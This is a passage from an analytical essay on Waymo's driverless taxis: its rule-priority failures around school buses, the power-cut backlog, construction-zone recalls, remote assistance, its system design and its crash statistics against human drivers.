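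Prakken also distinguished between reasoning about the law and behaving lawfully. Software that advises a judge has to produce legal arguments, but a car only has to do what the law requires. Engineers can therefore write the rules into the car's software, train it on examples of good driving, or do both. The drawback of training is that people often break traffic laws, so recordings of their driving include violations.

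### Ranking rules with a rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a method for writing the ranking down, which the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. They describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. It has three parts:

1. A *realization* is one complete way that events could go, including the car's path and everybody else's.
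2. A *rule* gives each realization a number. Zero means that the car kept the rule, and higher numbers mean worse violations.
3. A *rulebook* puts the rules in order of priority. Engineers may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

Realization *x* is then at least as good as realization *y* if, for every rule *r* on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ on which *x* does better:

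*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*) implies that some *r*′ above *r* has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

When the engineers have ranked all the rules, the software compares two plans on the top rule and moves down to the next only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. A car that has to break a rule will break the least important one it can, as mildly as possible. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing priorities. Adding a rule at the bottom, for example, preserves them because the new rule can only break ties.

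The double-parked van makes a good test. Suppose an oncoming car is approaching, the van will stay for ten minutes, and the rulebook has four rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, avoid forcing an oncoming driver to brake, stay on one's own side of a solid line, and lose no time. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Collision | Forced braking (metres a second) | Time over the line (seconds) | Time lost (seconds) |
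|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Pull out at once | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Wait for the oncoming driver to stop and wave, then pull out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

All three plans tie on collisions. Pulling out at once is eliminated because it is worst on forced braking. Of the other two, only staying behind the van avoids crossing the solid line, so the car waits there for ten minutes. Crossing could have saved 592 seconds, but under a strict ranking, no amount of time saved can make up for breaking a higher-ranked rule.

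The car can be made to pass the van by adding a rule against staying stuck behind a stationary obstruction, ranked just above the rule about the solid line. Waiting scores 600 on the new rule and pulling out after the wave scores 8, so the car pulls out, as a sensible driver would. Behind a moving cyclist, which is not a stationary obstruction, every plan scores zero on the new rule, so the car stays in its lane. Ranking lost time above the solid line would also get the car past the van, but it is a worse fix because the car would then cross the line whenever a cyclist slowed it down. Saving even one second would justify any amount of time on the wrong side.

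The repair works only if the software correctly detects that the van has parked, and a high-priority rule can do a lot of damage when the software applies it by mistake. If the van is queuing for a red light, waiting behind it should score zero. Suppose the software estimates a 1 per cent chance that the van has parked, and multiplies the scores by that chance. Waiting now scores 6 on the new rule and pulling out scores 0.08, so a 1 per cent chance is enough to make the car overtake the queue. Engineers can program the software to ignore unlikely possibilities, but they have to choose the cut-off themselves.

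### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus from either direction must stop if its red lights are flashing, and wait until the bus moves off, the signals stop or the bus driver waves them on. The main exception is on roads with separate carriageways, where traffic on the far side may keep going. Georgia's law is broadly similar. Many buses also have a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side.

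NHTSA began its investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA told Waymo that the car, with nobody in the driver's seat, had come out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus and driven past the extended stop arm on the other side.

The school district in Austin, Texas, then wrote that it had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, according to The Robot Report. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software. In one case, quoted by Government Technology, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it and "while the student was still in the road". Atlanta's schools reported six violations, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

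Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Waymo declined, saying its latest fixes were sufficient, but announced a voluntary recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that the highest safety standards include "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

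Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars. The cars usually did slow down or stop. What went wrong came afterwards:

1. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
2. A new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
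3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it might be holding up the bus, or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to get out of the way, while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

The software ranked its rules in the wrong order, the same kind of rule problem as with the van in the queue. It had a rule about staying stopped and a rule about not obstructing buses, and the second could override the first. This had apparently done no harm before, because the older predictions had not led the software to classify a waiting car as obstructing the bus. The software also misjudged the bus driver's intentions. A driver who has put out a stop arm wants the cars around her to stay where they are, so a waiting car is not in her way.

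Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The cars now prioritize staying put for a school bus over getting out of the way. The company knew of 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued after the update. Austin's count had reached 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The best-documented later case happened on 12 January 2026 on East Oltorf Street, a two-way road with no central divider. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video.

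An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane on the same side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

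The software had done almost everything right. It stopped before anyone else, identified a possible school bus, and requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain. The person who responded gave the wrong answer, which the November update could not have prevented. This was still a failure of Waymo's service, because the company designed the question and chose to let the car act on a single answer. A more cautious design could have kept the car waiting until its own cameras no longer showed a stop arm.

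In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That doesn't show that the update made no difference, because the faulty version was in general use for about two months and the period since has been much longer. If 40 per cent of the incidents fell in those two months and 60 per cent in the next six months of school, the monthly rate would have dropped by half. The public can't calculate the real rates because the total is still undisclosed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. The query is not a finding of fault, and the NTSB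 had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account.

People are bad at this too. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day and scales up the result. For the 2022–23 school year it estimated more than 43.5 million. That gives a rough benchmark:

- 3.2 trillion miles a year ÷ 43.5 million ≈ one illegal pass every 74,000 miles
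- 2 million miles a week ÷ 74,000 ≈ 27 a week for a fleet the size of Waymo's in October 2025

The 25 reported cases in Austin and Atlanta built up over months, so Waymo's cars may well have done better than people even with the fault. The comparison is very loose, because bus drivers across the country counted the cases involving human drivers, while the 25 cases come from only two districts. Taxis also do much of their driving at night and at weekends, when no school buses are out. Waymo's safety board looked at figures for human drivers and still decided on the recall.

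The five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street that morning also show the drawback of learning from recorded driving, because software that imitated them would have learned to pass the bus.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. In California, drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, going on when it is safe. Many of Waymo's cars stopped and stayed there, some in the middle of junctions, and traffic backed up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

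Three days after the power cut, Waymo published its explanation in a post called *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its software already treated dark signals as four-way stops, and the fleet had navigated more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

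The 7,000 is hard to interpret without the number of signals at which cars got stuck. The explanation itself is believable, because a modest overload can immobilise a large part of a fleet. Suppose that 800 cars are out, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and that each car normally asks for help once every two hours of driving. (These figures are invented.)

- On a normal day, requests arrive at 800 ÷ 120 ≈ 7 a minute, and staff answer them at once.
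- In a power cut, each car asks once every 10 minutes. With every car moving, requests would arrive at 80 a minute, which is twice what the staff can handle.
- Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving ask only 40 times a minute. That happens when 400 are moving and 400 are waiting.
- Staff need 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes to work through 400 requests, so each car stands still for about 10 minutes at a time.

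Half the fleet would then be blocking the road, even though every car had the right rule and every answer from the staff was correct. A company can staff for the average number of requests only if cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, and a power cut makes them all need help at once.

It is reasonable to ask about one dark signal, since the light might be hidden behind a lorry or too faint for the camera, but by the two-hundredth the explanation is obvious and asking wastes time. A person driving through the city that evening would have noticed the dark shop windows and expected the next signal to be out as well. Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about a power cut, so that they can go through junctions more decisively and have less need to work out the context for themselves.

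California has since made companies responsible for some of this. Its new rules, dated 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026), set standards for remote staff and allow emergency areas that driverless cars must leave and stay out of until the incident is over, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The order to clear an area goes to the company, which passes it to its cars. McCarthy proposed something close to this when he conceded that his automatic chauffeur could not obey a police officer's spoken instructions.

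### Cones and closure signs

A lane that a work crew has closed looks much like an open one. The paint is unchanged, and the cones along its edge may stand 15 metres or more apart, which leaves room for a car to drive between them. People use the cones as a signal to keep out, but a program that looks for free space may find that the closed lane is the emptiest on the road.

Waymo described two groups of mistakes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed on 17 June and which covers 3,871 cars:

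- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs saying that a ramp was closed, and drove past them into planned roadworks.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The Phoenix cases are simple failures of recognition. The Bay Area cases are more complicated, since a good driver would also steer through a line of cones if a lorry overturned in front of her and the lane beyond were empty. Neither "stay out of closed lanes" nor "avoid hazards" should therefore always outrank the other. The right choice depends on how serious the hazard is and whether anybody is working behind the cones. A rulebook can handle this, but engineers would have to split hazards into several rules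 and rank each one against the rule on closed lanes.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May. In an amended report to NHTSA, it said it updated them all between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. A local news outlet reported that the return came in late July. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for better warning of planned closures and more help from remote staff.

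The update did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Waymo counted eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The fleet had grown by about a sixth and Waymo has not said how many freeway miles it drove in either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But an update that worked as intended should have produced a much clearer improvement.

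The incidents also came in clusters. Five cars made the same mistake on one day in Phoenix, seven did so on one day in the Bay Area, and on 5 November three entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to misread a set of cones in the same way until somebody intervenes, whereas if one human driver misreads them, the next will often get it right.

### The traffic break and the hidden officer

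On 6 November a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind highway patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give a crew time to clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

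The motoring journalist Mack Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, he recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed back because an officer swerving about with the lights on "probably isn't looking for a race". He knew no rule for the situation, so he worked out what to do from what the officer was evidently trying to achieve. A plausible explanation for the Waymo's behaviour is that its software treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle and looked for a way round. If so, it failed to apply the rule that police directions override everything else, because it didn't recognise the weaving as a direction.

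California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Before the cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had been offering them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

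Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November, and for now it is keeping driverless cars off freeways, which removes the danger without improving how the software handles closed lanes.

The other recall concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions but was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. The car had apparently stopped as directed but did not stay stopped. A person would assume that the order to stop still held while a passing van hid the officer. Logicians treat the assumption that things stay as they are until something changes them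 as another default. The Cruise car in San Francisco lost track of the woman beneath it in a similar way. Waymo finished the update for its cars' fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Comparable figures for human drivers are hard to find. Around 900 people a year die in crashes in American roadworks, nearly all involving human drivers, but that number doesn't measure how often people drive into closed lanes.

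### Rules, exceptions and help

The episodes look alike in news reports, but the causes differ.

| Episode | What the software got right | What failed | State of the fix in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Usually slowed or stopped | Ranking: keeping out of the way of buses came before staying stopped | In place since November 2025. NHTSA is reviewing it |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Stopped and asked for help | Human help: the answer was wrong | No separate recall |
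| Power cut, December 2025 | Knew the rule for dark signals | Human help: too many requests at once | Waymo announced an update for the whole fleet |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | | Recognition: missed the closure signs | Updated in June 2026, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Avoided other hazards | Ranking, recognition or both | The same update. Driverless cars are now off freeways |
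| Traffic break, November 2026 | | Recognition, apparently: missed that the police were giving an order | Driverless cars are off freeways |
| Hidden officer, 2026 | Followed the officer at first | The exception lapsed when the officer was out of sight | In place since 6 November 2026 |

Most of these situations were foreseeable, since school buses, dark signals, closed ramps and police officers all appear in driving handbooks. The failures are therefore not examples of the qualification problem, in which nobody can list every exception. The traffic break comes closest to being one, since many drivers have never heard of it. Waymo's engineers knew about the other situations, but the cars still had trouble determining when an exception had begun, whether it still applied, and how much it mattered relative to other considerations.

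Mistakes in ranking priorities seem to be the easiest to fix. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school bus incident to correct the ranking in every car, though its cars kept passing buses for at least one other reason. Failures to recognise closed roads have proved much harder to fix. The first car drove past a closure sign in Phoenix on 11 April 2026. More than seven months and one full software update later, Waymo still had no remedy that would let its driverless cars back on the freeway.

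## Waymo's driverless taxi service: how it works and how safe it is

Waymo kept expanding on city streets while its engineers worked on these faults. Its taxis are the closest anyone has come to what the forecasters of the 2010s promised, since a passenger can summon an empty car and ride it across San Francisco. The service is still level 4, and its operating domain no longer includes California's freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports.

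Waymo's driverless service grew slowly at first. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The cars had completed only a million driverless miles when Waymo reviewed them in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). Weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By February 2026, a fleet of 3,000 cars was giving 400,000 rides and driving four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

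Waymo was then in six cities. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on a single day in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by October it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Most of the cars are still in a few places. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 are in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Fortune put the national total at more than half a million rides a week in November. California accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

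Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

### From sensors to steering

Two company posts describe the current design, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Somewhat simplified, a car drives like this:

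1. Three kinds of sensor cover the surroundings. Lidar measures shapes and distances, cameras pick up colours and writing, and radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog.
2. The computer combines the readings with a detailed map of the streets, so it can concentrate on whatever is moving or has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.
3. A neural network merges the sensor readings over time. It produces a list of objects, and also "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry whatever else training has found useful.
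4. A slower network, a vision-language model, interprets the camera pictures. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, so it can draw on knowledge from outside driving.
5. Another network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.
6. Separate software checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it fails.

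The embeddings should make prediction depend less on labels than it did in Uber's car in Tempe, because they can carry information about a pedestrian's shape and movement even if no label fits.

The vision-language model is the part of Waymo's system that looks most like common sense. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it may be clear. Software that looks only for free space would drive past, but the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. In 1971, Rodney Schmidt thought a driver needed this kind of general knowledge to decide what to do about a box in the road. However, Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and handle spatial information poorly, so Waymo uses the model only for hints. Neither post gives figures for how often the hints help.

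### Practising in simulation

Waymo first trains networks that are too large to run in a car. It then uses them as "teachers" for smaller "student" networks, which learn to reproduce the teachers' outputs and run fast enough for driving.

Much of the practice takes place in simulation, among simulated road users who react to the car. Replaying a recorded journey isn't enough, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to anything the simulated car does. If the car edged out from behind a parked van in a replay, no one would make room for it. Waymo rewards or penalises the driving software according to how the simulated drive turns out. A separate program, the Critic, looks for poor driving on real roads. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the networks on them and tests the new version in the simulator.

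A newer simulator, the Waymo World Model, generates camera and lidar data for events that engineers could hardly stage. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, and shows it simulating how a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle might continue. This is a sensible way to practise for some rare events, but if the model has learned the wrong idea of how drivers behave, the car will learn the same mistake. Simulation also makes it harder to judge how well the car generalises, since a car that copes with a wrong-way driver may have already met thousands of them in simulation.

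Most of the car's competence comes from its sensors and the networks that interpret scenes, predict and plan. Other parts of the service simplify the task. The map saves the car from working out every lane and junction from scratch, the limits on the service area keep it out of places Waymo has not prepared for, and remote staff make some of the judgements. The software that checks each path can block some bad plans, but it doesn't make the car more skilful.

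### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. That month Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they used such staff and published their replies together. In the first reply, Interiano (2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*) says Aurora's staff give its lorries advice that the software may ignore. Waymo's letter in the same collection describes a similar arrangement in more detail.

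About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and the next free agent answers, usually within seconds. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. They may check whether a passenger has left a car dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. It can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had done so only in training.

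The staffing figures limit how much help the cars can get. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour (an assumed figure), about 1,600 are moving at any moment. Even if all 70 agents were always busy, they could attend to only about 4 per cent of those cars at once, so people are certainly not driving the fleet remotely. But the agents could still help very often. If each question took ten seconds, they could answer about 25,000 an hour, or about one for every mile the fleet drives.

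How often the cars ask people for help would be some of the best evidence of how much common sense the software lacks. None of the seven companies would disclose this figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen over time and that the software resolves the vast majority before anybody answers. If so, a raw count of requests would exaggerate the cars' dependence on people, but Waymo could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did.

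The senator's office also objects that the staff in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of American ones, and that reaching them takes longer. The median delay is 0.25 seconds each way, compared with 0.15 seconds for staff in the United States. That delay would matter a great deal if the staff were steering, but it matters much less when they answer a question about a road closure while the software drives. Their knowledge of local rules seems a more serious concern, but the remote worker who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so employing only Americans would not have prevented that mistake. The incident supports the office's other complaint, that software which can reject bad advice may still follow it.

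### What more driving data buys

Language models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. In the Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of models that predict traffic. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. From five seconds of history, each model predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, generating their movements in small steps much as a language model generates words.

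They trained 84 models of different sizes, and measured how much probability each gave to what people actually did next. For the best model at each level of computing *C*, the error followed

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *L*<sub>∞</sub>

where *b* is negative. The first term shrinks as computing grows, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that remains however much a developer spends. The best use of ten times the computing was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

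The floor could mean that the models were nearing the limit of what anybody can predict about other people. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect more mundane causes, such as a limited dataset and crude inputs. The inputs are crude for reading intentions, since the models received only each road user's position, direction, speed and size, along with the road layout and traffic lights. A driver who slows down and waves somebody past a parked van would appear in this data only as a box slowing down. More hours of the same data couldn't teach a model what the wave meant, though they could teach it what such boxes usually do next.

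To test whether better prediction led to better driving, the researchers adapted the models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed less often. Waymo (2025) presents this as a sign that real driving will improve in the same way, which is plausible, but the experiment did not show it. The models never drove on a road, and two of the three kinds of failure measure how closely the car matched a human driver rather than how safely it drove.

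### Tesla's and Wayve's approach

Tesla and the London company Wayve rely more on a single network that learns to turn camera pictures into driving, an approach called "end-to-end" learning. Tesla uses only cameras, with no lidar. Wayve also builds its system around cameras, though it can use other sensors. It aims to supply carmakers with software that works in many countries without detailed maps. Relying mainly on cameras is attractive partly because it costs less, and it resembles John McCarthy's argument that a computer could drive using the same visual information as a person. If the approach works, a car should be able to enter a new city with much less preparation.

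Waymo argues that a single network is hard to inspect and sometimes makes things up. Its vice-president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He has an interest in persuading people that rivals can't skip Waymo's 15 years of work. Waymo's approach is also closer to the single-network approach than his argument suggests, because Waymo trains its own networks end to end and then adds the separate check.

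Results on the road would be stronger evidence than the argument, but more are available for some companies than others. Tesla began running some taxis in Austin without an employee aboard in January 2026. Its remote staff can drive a stopped car at up to 10 miles an hour, whereas other companies' staff give advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Wayve announced in 2025 that it would try driverless taxis in London with Uber. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage, so nobody outside Tesla can work out how often Tesla's driverless cars crash per mile.

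### The crash record and its critics

Waymo compares its cars' crashes over the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 with an estimate for human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

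The injury rates work out to about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. The human figure comes from the same adjusted police records as the estimate for pedestrian crashes, and excludes freeways. It rightly counts vehicles involved in crashes instead of crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash in police records but would count once for each car's fleet. Counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

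The most questionable step is the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the figure for human drivers falls to about 696 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 to 74 per cent, which is still large.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how the software performs against a sober, attentive person, though it fairly shows what happens when a Waymo replaces an average driver. The age of the car seems to matter little. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

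Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. But airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied, and airbag crashes show the same 82 per cent reduction, so empty cars can't explain much of the gap. A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves into a lamp post to avoid a taxi that has stopped dead in the road.

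The best independent check is an IIHS study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers judged which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than for human drivers over the same distance. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city. Waymos had 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The method depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes count, but they had no stake in the result.

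Waymo's cars were in 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's total. A car can avoid many junction crashes by never running a red light, but it can do less to avoid being hit from behind. Some drivers may have run into a Waymo because it braked unexpectedly, as happened with earlier self-driving cars in California.

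### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Injuries are common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016) they used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation for a fleet with no deaths at all is short:

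1. If the true rate is *F* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*<sup>−*Fn*</sup>.
2. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *F*, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent.
3. So *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *F* = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, about 275 million miles. McCarthy's figure of 25,000 car-years, or about 250 million miles, was close to theirs, although he started from a much higher death rate. Waymo's fleet of February 2026 could drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it would be carrying paying passengers.

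At 271 million miles, Waymo had nearly reached the target. However, the target applies only if nobody has died, and at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles at a red light, one of which was an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then struck the rider. Each death raises the distance required:

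| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused would mean leaving them out of the human rate too, which includes people whose cars were hit while waiting at a light. With both deaths included, the record says very little about whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles on average, and two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts a death once however many vehicles were involved. If the proper benchmark is 50 per cent higher, the chance of two or fewer deaths is still about 18 per cent.

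Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths, so the better evidence is indirect. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance. Fatal crashes are mostly more violent versions of crashes that injure people, so Waymo's cars very probably kill fewer people per mile as well. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who caused the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

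Changes to the software weaken all this evidence, as they would have in McCarthy's proposed test. Most of the miles are recent, which helps, but the school bus fault showed that a new version can be worse than the last in some respect.

### New cities and the first winter

The record also covers the places Waymo expanded to later. If the software had mainly memorised the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco, the crash rate should have jumped there.

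| Area | Public driverless service since | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate did not jump. Austin has the lowest rate of the five cities, and Atlanta's is slightly below that of Los Angeles. The Atlanta figure is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could be twice as high, but that would still be far below the human estimate. Human drivers' crash rates vary more than threefold among the five cities, while Waymo's vary much less. Waymo's percentage advantage is therefore much larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, although its cars crash at similar rates in both.

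Waymo's expansion is good evidence that its system can generalise from one American city to another, with some help. Waymo maps each area and tests its cars there before they carry passengers, and it decides when they are ready. A person who moves from Phoenix to Atlanta can drive on the first day without such preparation. The preparation seems to be getting quicker, since Waymo took more than five years to reach its first six cities and about eight months to add nine more. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Better software is probably part of the reason, and so is money, since Waymo raised $5 billion in debt that month.

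Low crash rates also don't mean that the cars understood every situation they encountered. The school bus violations happened in Austin and Atlanta, two of the places where the crash figures look best, and none caused a collision.

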